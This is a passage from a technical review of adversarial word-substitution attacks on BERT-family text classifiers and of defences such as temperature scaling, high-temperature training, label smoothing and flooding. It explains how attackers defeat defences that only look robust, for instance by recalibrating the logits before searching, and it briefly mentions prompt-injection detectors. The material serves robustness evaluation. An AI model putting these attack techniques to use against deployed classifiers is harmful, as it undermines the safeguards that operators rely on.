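Even so, 24% is a low pass rate, and Xu and colleagues report far better ratings for SP-Attack. Their judges agreed that the altered text still belonged to its original class in 87% of cases on AG News and 93% on film reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. These ratings measure something different from Hauser and colleagues' test. Replacing a word in a football report with "Linux" changes what the report says, so it would fail that test, but the text is still about football and the classifier is still wrong to call it technology news. The label is what matters when judging a classifier's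 errors. For similarity, however, SP-Attack's texts scored only 3.47 out of 5 on AG News, between "not sure" and "agree".

In some tasks, a small change in meaning can change the right answer. Judges in a 2024 competition examined BeamAttack's output for a fact-checking task and found that 7% of the texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues attribute this to deletions and to replacements chosen to fit the context without regard to the original word. Nearly all of the texts came from attacks on a RoBERTa model with adversarial training, which probably required more drastic changes to fool than an ordinary BERT would.

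A rough correction is to multiply each success rate by the share of examples that kept their label. For BERT on AG News, that lowers SP-Attack from 82.7% to about 72% and TextFooler from 65.2% to about 52%. On film reviews, SP-Attack drops from 93.5% to about 87% and TextFooler from 72.4% to about 50%. The corrected figures are probably still too high, because Xu and colleagues had people rate only 100 texts per dataset, and SP-Attack, TextFooler and CLARE had all succeeded on each one. These are probably the easiest texts to attack, and harder ones may need cruder changes.

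## Output temperature and the illusion of robustness

The simplest way to change a classifier's confidence is to divide all its logits by the same positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and lower ones push the top class's probability towards 100%. Engineers usually fit $T$ after training by minimizing the loss on held-out labelled texts, without changing the network's weights.

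Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class doesn't depend on $T$. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that temperature scaling therefore can't change whether a text and its paraphrase get the same label.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same thing for classifiers that detect prompt injection (instructions planted in a text for an AI model to follow). Temperature scaling roughly halved the calibration error of two fine-tuned detectors, but the share of difficult harmless inputs they wrongly flagged stayed at 38.25% for the one built on DeBERTa and 47.02% for the one built on DistilBERT.

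With two classes, changing the temperature also doesn't change how texts rank by confidence. A reviewer who checks the least confident tenth of the predictions will see the same texts and catch the same errors at every temperature.

### What the attacker can see

In a two-class task, if $g$ is the gap between the correct class's logit and the other one, the probability of the correct class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

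The label flips when $g$ drops below zero, whatever the temperature. Suppose a text has a gap of 4, and changing one word reduces it to 3. The classifier still gets the text right, but the label is closer to flipping, and a score-based attack has to detect that drop to identify the change as worth keeping.

| Temperature | Probability at gap 4 | Probability at gap 3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9820 | 0.9526 | 0.0294 |
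| 0.01 | $1 - 2 \times 10^{-174}$ | $1 - 5 \times 10^{-131}$ | $5 \times 10^{-131}$ |
| 1000 | 0.50100 | 0.50075 | 0.00025 |

At $T = 1$ the drop is easy to see. At $T = 0.01$ it is lost to rounding. Computers usually store a network's outputs as 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so both probabilities are stored as exactly 1. The attacker sees no change until the gap has shrunk to about 0.17, when the label is close to flipping. At $T = 1000$ the drop is tiny, but 32-bit numbers can represent it. It disappears if the operator rounds to three decimals, because both probabilities become 0.501.

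If computers stored probabilities exactly, temperature would make no difference to TextFooler in a two-class task. To test the effect in practice, Raina and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by importance, using a DeBERTa classifier and then the same classifier with its confidence pushed close to 100%. The rank correlation between the two lists averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean the same order. Exact arithmetic would have given 1 for TextFooler, so rounding is the most likely cause of its low correlation. PWWS multiplies two scores for each word, so changing the temperature could reorder its list even without rounding.

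Rounding disrupts the search at two points. When word scores tie, TextAttack, the toolkit used in these experiments, ranks the words in an order unrelated to their importance. Rounding does more damage in the next step, when the attack tries substitutes. In Jin and colleagues' published algorithm, TextFooler keeps a substitute that doesn't flip the label only if it lowers the probability of the correct class. If that probability rounds to 1 both before and after the substitution, the attack discards the substitute and moves to the next word with the text unchanged. It can still find adversarial examples that need one change, but it can't work towards those that need two or three.

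### Attacking a recalibrated copy

An attacker who can read the logits can avoid the problem by searching on a rescaled copy of the classifier. Raina and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Choose a new temperature, $T_a$, using labelled texts.
2. Divide the classifier's logits by $T_a$ and run the attack on the result.
3. Submit the altered texts to the original classifier.

Nothing is lost in the third step, because the copy and the original give every text the same label.

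They tried two ways of choosing $T_a$. The cheaper is ordinary temperature scaling, which fits $T_a$ to clean validation data by minimizing the average negative log-probability of the correct class. The other looks for the temperature at which the attack does most harm:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T Q(T)$$

Here $Q(T)$ is the classifier's accuracy on texts altered by an attack that searched at temperature $T$. Computing $Q(T)$ once requires attacking a whole validation set. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug, which alters characters inside words. They first compared $T = 1$ with $T = 10$ to see whether raising or lowering the temperature helped the attacker, then ran up to ten rounds of a standard method for finding the lowest point of a curve. The method suits curves with a single dip, and theirs had roughly that shape, with accuracy high at both extremes of temperature and low in between.

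The study covers six datasets, three models (DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT) and four attacks, but the experiments that change only the output temperature use three of the datasets. These are DeBERTa's accuracies on Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews, called MR in other studies) after each attack. Accuracy before the attack was 88.96% in every column.

| Attack | Unmodified | Confidence raised | Raised, $T_a$ fitted to clean data | Confidence lowered | Lowered, $T_a$ fitted to clean data | Lowered, $T_a$ fitted to the attack |
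|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% | 32.18% | 31.52% | 21.98% |
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% | 31.21% | 31.52% | 31.44% |

Raising confidence cut TextFooler's attack success rate from 80.0% to 38.9%, but recalibration, which takes little compute, brought it back to 80.0%. The other three attacks also recovered almost completely, so the apparent gain in robustness was not real.

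Raina and colleagues don't split successful attacks by the number of words changed, so they don't report ASR1. But if near-total confidence reduces TextFooler to testing one change at a time, it should still find most one-word attacks and miss those that need several words. Its remaining successes should then mostly be one-word changes, and the rates are about right for that. With confidence raised, TextFooler succeeded on 38.9% of film reviews and 9.6% of AG News texts, while Xu and colleagues' ASR1 for TextFooler against an ordinary BERT was 35.6% and 11.1%. The models and attack settings differ, so some of the agreement may be luck. BAE also fits the pattern. Its success rate fell the least of any attack on film reviews, where Xu and colleagues found that two-thirds of its successes changed only one word, compared with half of TextFooler's.

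Lowering confidence had a much smaller effect on film reviews. TextFooler's ASR fell from 80.0% to 76.4%, and BAE's hardly changed. With lowered confidence, the model's mean confidence on ordinary reviews was 50.00007%. Near one half, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so there are roughly a dozen distinct values between 50% and that average. The attacker therefore still gets a coarse signal.

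The low-compute recalibration failed on the lowered-confidence version, and the attack recovered only with the optimized temperature. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble finding the right temperature because it lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. A bigger obstacle may be that the loss barely responds to small changes in temperature when all the logit gaps are around three millionths. Under plain gradient descent, their 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would move the temperature less than 0.0001 from its starting value of 1, but it needs to fall to around a millionth. Mean confidence after the fit was still 50.00004%. Searching over the logarithm of the temperature would probably have made the low-compute recalibration work here too.

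BERT behaved much like DeBERTa. On the same reviews, its accuracy was 85.08% before the attack and 21.01% after TextFooler. Increasing its confidence raised accuracy under TextFooler to 45.84%, which reduced the ASR from 75.3% to 46.1%. Lowering its confidence barely changed accuracy under TextFooler (20.95%) and raised it only from 21.20% to 24.58% under PWWS and from 23.14% to 30.64% under DeepWordBug. The appendix with these figures has no recalibrated results for BERT, but an attacker who undoes the scaling recovers the unmodified classifier, whose accuracy under TextFooler is 21.01%.

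On AG News, lowering DeBERTa's confidence produced a large apparent gain in accuracy under TextFooler, from 31.63% to 59.17%. Raising its confidence took accuracy to 84.79%. The gain from lowering confidence may be partly due to AG News having four classes. At a very high temperature, the probability of the correct class depends on how far its logit is above the average of all the logits, while the label depends on whether any other logit is higher. For example, a business story might have logits of 6 for business, 3 for technology and 0 for each of the other two classes. One word change raises technology to 5. Another leaves technology alone and raises the other two to 2 each. At $T = 1$ these changes lower the probability of "business" to 0.73 and 0.92, so the attacker keeps the first, which has nearly flipped the label. At $T = 1000$ they lower it to 0.25081 and 0.25069, so the attacker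 keeps the second, which brings the label no closer to flipping. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a set of tweets with six emotion classes, lowering confidence only raised accuracy from 5.77% to 6.78%.

Fitting the temperature to clean data takes much less computation than fitting it to the attack. It needs one prediction per validation text and a short calculation, and the queries look like ordinary use to the operator of an online classifier. Fitting to the attack means running around a dozen complete attacks, each on about 1,070 texts in the case of Rotten Tomatoes. An operator may notice so many near-identical queries and block them. Both methods also need the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. If a service returns only probabilities that read 1.0, no temperature can restore the lost differences. Researchers who test their own defences have the logits,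 and Raina and colleagues recommend that they always at least fit a temperature to clean data.

A fitted temperature has some value for the defender too. After fitting, the raised-confidence DeBERTa had a mean confidence of 90.4% on ordinary reviews and 75.9% on reviews attacked with PWWS, compared with 97.1% and 86.0% for the unmodified version. So calibration took ten points off the confidence on attacked texts and seven off the confidence on ordinary ones, without changing how many attacks succeed. (The same table gives the unmodified classifier an ECE of 48.8%. At 89% accuracy and 97% mean confidence, the ECE can't exceed about 14%, so the averages are a better guide.)

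A single temperature scales the classifier's outputs in the same way for attacked and ordinary texts. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) considers methods that explain a prediction by altering parts of the input, and fits a separate temperature for each level of alteration. Whoever runs such a method knows how much of the input they altered, but a defender doesn't know whether an attacker changed a text, or how many words they changed.

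### Overconfidence by accident

A defence can produce this illusion even if nobody changes the output temperature. Raina and colleagues found a case when they adapted Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method that Latorre and colleagues proposed in 2023 and tested on images. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. On film reviews attacked with TextFooler, the DDi-trained DeBERTa had 56.54% accuracy, compared with 17.82% for the ordinary version. But the DDi-trained model's mean confidence was 99.97%, and its accuracy under TextFooler fell to 18.36% after it was recalibrated on clean data.

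They traced the overconfidence to one line of the training procedure, gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every step. When they replaced it with clipping, which shortens only gradients above a limit, mean confidence returned to 97.16%. Normalization had the same effect without adversarial training. An ordinary DeBERTa trained with it scored 47.22% under TextFooler before recalibration and 18.79% after. This is probably because gradients normally shrink as the network fits its training data, but normalization keeps the steps long, so the logits keep growing.

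Skipping the check can lead a developer to choose the wrong version of a defence. Raina and colleagues trained versions of DDi with different amounts of search for harmful alterations, then attacked each one with PWWS.

| Altered examples per text | Search steps per example | Accuracy after PWWS | After PWWS on recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |
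| 5 | 7 | 31.68% | 29.92% |

The version with the best score before recalibration had the worst score afterwards. The gains from standard adversarial training without normalization hardly changed after recalibration, but they were smaller to begin with. PGD, one widely used method, raised accuracy under TextFooler by only about two points.

### Transferred examples and hard-label attacks

A tester could avoid temperatures by finding adversarial examples on an ordinary classifier and submitting them to the defended one. Raina and colleagues tried this against the DDi-trained DeBERTa.

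| Attack | Search on the defended classifier | Examples transferred from the ordinary classifier | Search on a recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.54% | 52.47% | 18.36% |
| PWWS | 61.07% | 50.00% | 23.08% |
| DeepWordBug | 66.73% | 48.53% | 22.89% |
| BAE | 39.18% | 48.91% | 31.80% |

The figures are accuracies after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Transfer attacks revealed a small part of the illusory robustness in three cases and were weaker than a direct attack in the fourth. Two separately trained networks have slightly different decision boundaries, and these attacks stop as soon as a text crosses the first network's boundary, so many of the resulting texts will still be on the correct side of the second's. Failed transfers are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

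Hard-label attacks are a cleaner test, since they use only the predicted class, which temperature can't change. All four attacks in the study use probabilities, so Raina and colleagues have no hard-label results. A typical hard-label attack begins with a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong. It then moves words back towards the original, one at a time, and undoes any step that restores the correct label. For example, an attack might start from "A quaint and mildly laughable movie" and put back "film" and then "gently" while the label stays wrong. If putting back "charming" then corrects the label, the attack keeps "quaint".

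If a defence halves TextFooler's success rate but a hard-label attack with a fixed number of queries succeeds as often as before, the defence has probably only disrupted TextFooler's search. If both success rates fall, the gain in robustness is more likely to be real, although a hard-label attack can also run out of queries, and it has less information than TextFooler for choosing them.

A tester can measure a classifier's robustness to single-word attacks without a search, by submitting every one-word variant and looking only at the labels. A 20-word review with 50 candidate substitutes per word has 1,000 such variants. Testing them all gives an exact success rate for that list of substitutes, which temperature can't affect. The same review has 475,000 two-word variants, so multi-word attacks need a signal to guide the search. Disrupting that signal can make a classifier look robust to them.

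### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also tried to gain real robustness by raising the temperature during training, to 200 in their main experiment. The loss is then the negative log-probability of the correct class at that temperature. At $T = 1$, a text with a logit gap of 4 in favor of the correct class has a loss of 0.018. At $T = 200$, the same gap gives a probability of 0.505 and a loss of 0.68, and the gap would have to reach 800 to bring the loss down to 0.018.

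Training at a high temperature also spreads the push to widen gaps more evenly across texts. The push on each text's gap is proportional to $1 - p$. At $T = 1$, this is 0.018 for a text with a gap of 4 and 0.5 for a text on the boundary between the classes, so training mostly leaves the first text alone. At $T = 200$, the two values are 0.495 and 0.5, so training keeps widening the gap even for texts the network already classifies easily. Raina and colleagues confirmed that the gaps were much larger after training at $T = 100$, and they argue that an attack must then shift the network's output further to flip the label.

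However, wide gaps alone don't make a classifier robust. Multiplying all of a network's final weights by 200 makes the gaps 200 times as wide, but it also makes the effect of every word change 200 times as large. A synonym that took the gap from 4 to −1 would now take it from 800 to −200, so the label would still flip. Training makes a classifier more robust only if the gaps grow by a larger factor than the effects of word changes.

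Image researchers had already encountered this problem with defensive distillation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as training one network at a high temperature, then training a second network of the same size at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network then runs at $T = 1$. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that this training enlarges the logits in proportion to the temperature, which hides the gradients that attackers rely on. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that dividing the logits by $T$ made the gradients usable again, and concludes that the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

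Raina and colleagues left out the distillation and recalibrated every classifier on clean data before attacking it, and some of the gain remained. On film reviews, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 18.79% with ordinary training and 26.83% with training at $T = 200$, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 78.8% to 69.4%. Without recalibration, the classifier trained at $T = 200$ would have scored 56.62% under TextFooler, so about four-fifths of its apparent improvement was illusory. The gains after recalibration were 10 points under PWWS, 14 under DeepWordBug and 3 under BAE.

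Training BERT at $T = 100$ raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.01% to 27.12% and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 75.3% to 68.0%. Its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

Both DeBERTa classifiers in this comparison used gradient normalization because it protects ordinary accuracy at high temperatures, although it also causes overconfidence. Without normalization, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 85.12% at $T = 200$, and accuracy under TextFooler was 26.85%, practically the same as with it. The loss gradient contains a factor of $1/T$, which makes training steps very small at $T = 200$. Normalization cancels that factor, which may be why it helps.

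Results varied between datasets. For each of its five datasets, this table uses the temperature that gave the highest accuracy after the TextFooler attack, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

| Dataset | Training texts | Training temperature | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 8,530 | 200 | 88.56 → 87.55 | 18.79 → 26.83 |
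| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,670 | 10 | 87.46 → 88.21 | 38.83 → 43.92 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 8,550 | 10 | 83.70 → 84.21 | 5.43 → 9.17 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 16,000 | 200 | 92.72 → 85.67 | 6.53 → 11.82 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 105,000 | 50 | 93.17 → 93.00 | 20.71 → 23.46 |

The gains on MRPC and QNLI are within the variation between training runs, and the method lowered ordinary accuracy on tweets by seven points. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler at $T = 20$ fell from 29.46% to 23.50% with the full 96,000 training texts, but rose from 32.33% to 38.33% with only 10,000. Raina and colleagues do not establish why. QNLI, the other large dataset, had the smallest gain of the five, so a high training temperature may help mainly when training data are scarce.

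Adding adversarial training to the high temperature made little difference. On film reviews, four adversarial training methods combined with $T = 200$ reached between 24.55% and 27.36% under TextFooler, about the same as the high temperature alone.

These results don't include the number of words changed either, so it isn't clear whether training at a high temperature protects against single-word or multi-word attacks. If the gaps have grown relative to the effect of changing a word, some texts that used to need one change will now need two, and ASR1 should fall by more than the overall ASR. Raina and colleagues also didn't report this classifier's confidence on its errors. It is probably very high before recalibration, given how much skipping that step inflated the classifier's scores.

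*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that high training temperatures gave image classifiers "enormous robustness" against gradient-based attacks that aim for any wrong label. Large logits disrupt these attacks, and defensive distillation once looked just as strong against them, so this claim also needs to be tested with rescaled logits.

Wang and Lin propose a defence called TTSO++ that sets a separate temperature for each input, with a higher temperature when the probabilities are spread more evenly across the classes. They argue that a fixed temperature can't suit both easy and difficult texts, and they report better robustness than earlier methods when TextFooler attacks a RoBERTa classifier. In a two-class task, a temperature of this kind changes no labels, and the text with the wider gap between its logits still gets the higher probability.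 If applied only at the output, it could hinder TextFooler through rounding but could not remove any adversarial examples. Any real gain would have to come from its effect on the weights during training, and would have to hold up under an attack on recalibrated logits.

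## Softer training targets and limits on training loss

Training at a high temperature widens the gaps between logits. Label smoothing and flooding keep these gaps narrower by removing the reward for widening them indefinitely. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class below 100%, and flooding stops the training loss from falling below a chosen floor. Neither method changes BERT's structure or needs adversarial examples, and both take about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

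### Why gaps keep growing, and where a softer target stops them

Ordinary training labels are "one-hot", which means that the correct class has a target probability of 1 and every other class has 0. The loss is the cross-entropy between these targets $y_k$ and the classifier's probabilities $p_k$:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit gap $g$ is

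$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = p - y$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $y$ is its target. With a target of 1, the push towards a wider gap is $1-p$, as in the previous section. It weakens from 0.018 at a gap of 4 to 0.0003 at a gap of 8 but never reaches zero.

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with an even spread over all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

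With two classes and $\alpha = 0.45$, the correct class gets 0.55 + 0.225 = 0.775 and the other class gets 0.225. The slope is zero when $p = 0.775$, which happens at a gap of ln(0.775 / 0.225), or 1.24. At a gap of 4 the slope is now +0.207, so training narrows the gap.

| Classes | $\alpha$ | Target for correct class | Target for each other class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
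| 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.6625 | 0.1125 | 1.77 |

A variant called adversarial label smoothing puts $1-\alpha$ on the correct class and all of $\alpha$ on the class to which the classifier currently assigns the lowest probability. Despite the name, it doesn't use adversarial examples. With two classes, only one wrong class can receive $\alpha$, so the variant is the same as standard smoothing with $\alpha$ doubled. At $\alpha = 0.45$ the targets are 0.55 and 0.45, and the logit gap that minimizes the loss is only 0.20.

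### Label smoothing under attack

The main study of label smoothing as a defence for BERT is *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, by Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022). They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT for three epochs with and without smoothing, then attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. Four of the five datasets appear in earlier sections. The fifth, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences in three classes, according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

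They used TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack. SemAttack is a white-box attack, so it has access to the network's gradients. For most experiments they set $\alpha$ to 0.45, because larger values did not lower attack success further. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against BERT and BERT's mean confidence on the successful adversarial examples, both in per cent, without and with smoothing.

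| Dataset | TextFooler: ASR | Confidence | BAE: ASR | Confidence | SemAttack: ASR | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4 → 88.9 | 78.4 → 63.6 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.9 → 68.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 | 80.1 → 64.6 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 92.5 → 92.0 | 67.9 → 58.3 | 62.1 → 61.2 | 74.3 → 62.4 | 83.2 → 76.3 | 68.8 → 58.2 |
| Yelp | 99.3 → 92.9 | 64.9 → 55.4 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 68.3 → 57.4 | 93.6 → 36.2 | 74.5 → 60.2 |
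| AG News | 88.3 → 77.5 | 59.0 → 42.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 60.7 → 44.0 | 52.7 → 30.5 | 62.3 → 45.0 |
| SNLI | 96.5 → 96.2 | 68.3 → 52.6 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 76.1 → 57.4 | 99.1 → 91.9 | 75.4 → 58.0 |

Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within a point of its original level. Both ASR and confidence fell in all 15 comparisons, with ASR falling by an average of about 5 points for both TextFooler and BAE and 25 points for SemAttack. On MR and SNLI, ASR fell by less than one point under TextFooler and BAE, which is within the variation of up to 2% that Yang and colleagues report between training runs. BERT remained very weak even where the gains were clearer. On SST-2, TextFooler still reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to about 10%, compared with about 3% for the ordinary one.

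Yang and colleagues also attacked classifiers on data from a different source than their training data, and the gains were generally smaller.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy before attack | TextFooler: ASR | Confidence | BAE: ASR | Confidence | SemAttack: ASR | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 92.5 → 92.4 | 99.6 → 98.3 | 60.8 → 54.3 | 63.7 → 60.7 | 64.3 → 55.7 | 95.8 → 68.2 | 68.4 → 57.5 |
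| SNLI → MNLI | 73.4 → 72.1 | 94.8 → 92.8 | 58.0 → 46.4 | 82.6 → 80.7 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 99.7 → 98.8 | 60.3 → 47.4 |

MNLI uses the same task as SNLI but takes its sentences from a wider range of sources. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on MR and tested it on SST-2, TextFooler's ASR was 90.9% with and without smoothing, but smoothing lowered BERT's confidence on the successful attacks from 69.5% to 58.4%.

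### Lower confidence without fewer errors

Confidence and ASR usually fell together in these experiments, but the size of one drop is a poor predictor of the size of the other. On SNLI, smoothing lowered BERT's confidence in BAE's successful examples by 19 points, the largest confidence drop in the first table, but lowered BAE's ASR by only 0.1 points.

In a few cases, the attack success rate (ASR) rose while confidence fell. BAE's ASR on SST-2 rose from 60.2% to 65.0% against ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, while ALBERT's confidence on the successful attacks fell from 83.7% to 70.2%. TextFooler's ASR against DistilBERT on MR rose by one percentage point.

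Different amounts of smoothing on AG News make the separation clearer.

| Training of BERT | TextFooler ASR | Confidence on successes |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets | 88.3% | 59.0% |
| Standard smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 78.4% | 55.2% |
| Standard smoothing, $\alpha = 0.45$ | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial smoothing, $\alpha = 0.45$ | 77.7% | 32.9% |

The lightest smoothing produced almost all of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) while lowering confidence by only four points. Heavier smoothing lowered confidence by another 22 points but barely changed ASR. On SST-2, however, TextFooler's ASR fell from 94.4% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 88.9% at $\alpha = 0.45$, so heavier smoothing can help. Still, a defender can't infer from lower confidence that attacks will fail more often.

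The results also fit the earlier point that the width of the logit gap doesn't determine robustness by itself. High training temperatures widen the gap and label smoothing narrows it, yet both can lower ASR.

### Would the gains survive rescaled logits?

Yang and colleagues didn't rerun their attacks with rescaled logits, the check that revealed the illusion of robustness in the previous section. How much this omission matters depends on the attack and the number of classes.

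The check would probably change little for TextFooler on two-class tasks, because most of the smoothed classifier's probabilities are far from the region where rounding hides differences. On AG News, which has four classes, some of the 11-point fall may come from a misdirected search.

The white-box results most need checking. SemAttack, like Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers, minimizes the sum of a term computed from the logits and a penalty for large alterations. Smoothing shrinks the logits, so if the penalty's weight stays the same, the penalty will count for more and the search may settle on alterations too small to flip the label. Multiplying the logits by a constant before the attack would show how much of the fall on Yelp, from 93.6% to 36.2%, comes from this effect.

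Smoothing may have another effect, which rescaling would not detect. It pulls every training text towards the same gap, 1.24 in the two-class case, whether the text is easy or difficult. If a classifier gives nearly the same gap to texts near the boundary and texts far from it, the attacker loses information about which changes bring the label closer to flipping. No temperature can restore that information, so a hard-label attack would be the better test.

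### Confidence on right and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues report mean confidence only for successful adversarial examples, so a comparison with confidence on correct predictions has to start from the training targets.

On SST-2 the target for the correct class is 77.5%. Suppose that an ordinary BERT has a mean confidence of about 97% on unaltered reviews, as the DeBERTa of Raina and colleagues did on film reviews, and that smoothing lowers this to the target. A single temperature of about 2.8, applied after ordinary training, would do the same. It would lower the confidences in the first table from 78.4% to about 61% for TextFooler, from 86.9% to about 66% for BAE and from 80.1% to about 62% for SemAttack. The smoothed BERT's actual figures were 64%, 68% and 65%. This calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they were single predictions, but it gives no sign that smoothing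 lowered confidence on errors any more than rescaling would have.

The study's additional white-box attack gives more direct evidence. It uses gradients to learn a probability distribution over word changes, then samples altered texts from it. When it fooled the ordinary BERT, the model was mostly very confident in its wrong prediction, so the attack evidently doesn't stop just past the decision boundary as TextFooler does.

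| Dataset | ASR | Confidence on successes | Smoothed target for correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.4 → 82.9 | 98.8 → 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Yelp | 99.9 → 87.0 | 99.2 → 76.5 | 77.5 |
| AG News | 98.6 → 68.9 | 95.4 → 63.3 | 66.3 |
| SNLI | 96.1 → 86.4 | 60.0 → 37.3 | 70.0 |

Smoothing lowered the confidence the classifier was trained to have in correct answers, but on the first three datasets its confidence in the errors caused by the attack was within about three points of that lower target. A confidence threshold could hardly separate these errors from ordinary correct predictions. On SNLI, however, the classifier's confidence in its errors was 37.3%, just above the 33.3% minimum for three classes.

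Smoothing reduces overconfident errors if "overconfident" means above a fixed confidence level, such as 90%. The study doesn't report how often an error on attacked text gets lower confidence than a correct prediction on ordinary text, which would be the useful figure for ranking predictions by confidence.

### One word or several

Yang and colleagues don't separately report successful attacks that changed only one word, so ASR1 is unknown for label smoothing. They plot the share of words that attacks changed, grouped by the classifier's confidence. In most cases, attacks on high-confidence texts had to change a larger share of the words when the classifier was trained with label smoothing. But smoothing generally lowers confidence, so a given confidence band contains different texts for the smoothed and unsmoothed classifiers.

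The adversarial examples also differed slightly more from the originals. For TextFooler on SST-2, mean similarity fell from 0.800 to 0.779, and perplexity, a language-model measure of how unnatural text is, rose from 400 to 448. If attacks need more changes, ASR1 should fall by more than ASR, as it did for SP-Defense.

Two one-word attacks fooled an ordinary classifier but not a smoothed one. One changed "at once half-baked and overheated" to "at once warm and overheated", and the other changed "no surprises" to "no surprise". Smoothing can therefore block one-word attacks, but two hand-picked examples aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

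Wang and Lin later tested both kinds of smoothing on six datasets and several models related to BERT, choosing $\alpha$ from five values between 0.1 and 0.5. They describe the robustness gains as significant for methods that add little complexity, though training at a high temperature did better. The seven existing defences they tested do not include focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right with confidence, or rewarding the classifier for spread-out probabilities.

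### A floor under the training loss

Flooding leaves the one-hot targets alone and limits how well the classifier may fit them. If $J$ is the ordinary training loss on a batch of texts and $b$ is the chosen floor, or flood level, the new loss is

$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b$$

Above the floor this equals $J$, and training proceeds as usual. Below the floor the slope changes sign, so the next step raises the loss. With a floor of 0.05, a batch with a loss of 0.08 leads to a normal step, and one with a loss of 0.03 leads to a reversed step. The training loss then hovers around the floor.

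Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, argue that this hovering makes BERT more robust. Suppose a step down with learning rate $\varepsilon$ is followed by a step up, and $g(\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss at weights $\theta$. The second step uses the gradient at the new position, so the two steps don't quite cancel out:

$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \lVert g(\theta_{n-1}) \rVert^2$$

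Each pair of steps therefore moves the weights towards a region where the gradient is small and the loss is flat, which other researchers have linked to robustness. But the effect of one pair is tiny, because the factor $\varepsilon^2/2$ is 0.0000000002 at a typical BERT learning rate of 0.00002. The derivation also treats consecutive batches as having the same loss function, although they contain different texts.

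The floor is hard to choose, and Liu and colleagues found that slight changes to it made a big difference to robustness. Flooding-X, their version of the method, looks for the training loss at which BERT is about to overfit:

1. Divide each training batch by class and compute the gradient for each class separately.
2. Take the cosine of the angle between one class's gradient in one batch and a different class's gradient in another. A positive value means that a small step that helps one group of texts also helps the other.
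3. Average these cosines over all pairs of classes and batches in a stretch of training. The average is the "gradient accordance".
4. Find the stretch in which the average crosses zero, and look for the floor among the training losses there.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the crossing. It defines a negative average as a sign of overfitting, but its analysis of the experiments describes the average going from negative to positive just as the test loss begins to rise. The second version is easier to explain. Early in training, BERT represents favourable and unfavourable reviews similarly, so their gradients pull the output weights in opposite directions. Once it separates the two classes, a single change to those weights can help both.

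Liu and colleagues trained BERT for ten epochs and attacked it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. TextBugger can misspell words as well as substitute them. For ordinary flooding, they used the best loss floor from a search in steps of 0.01. The success rates below are for the two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack (BERT / Flooding-X) | TextFooler ASR (BERT / flooding / Flooding-X) | BERT-Attack ASR (BERT / flooding / Flooding-X) |
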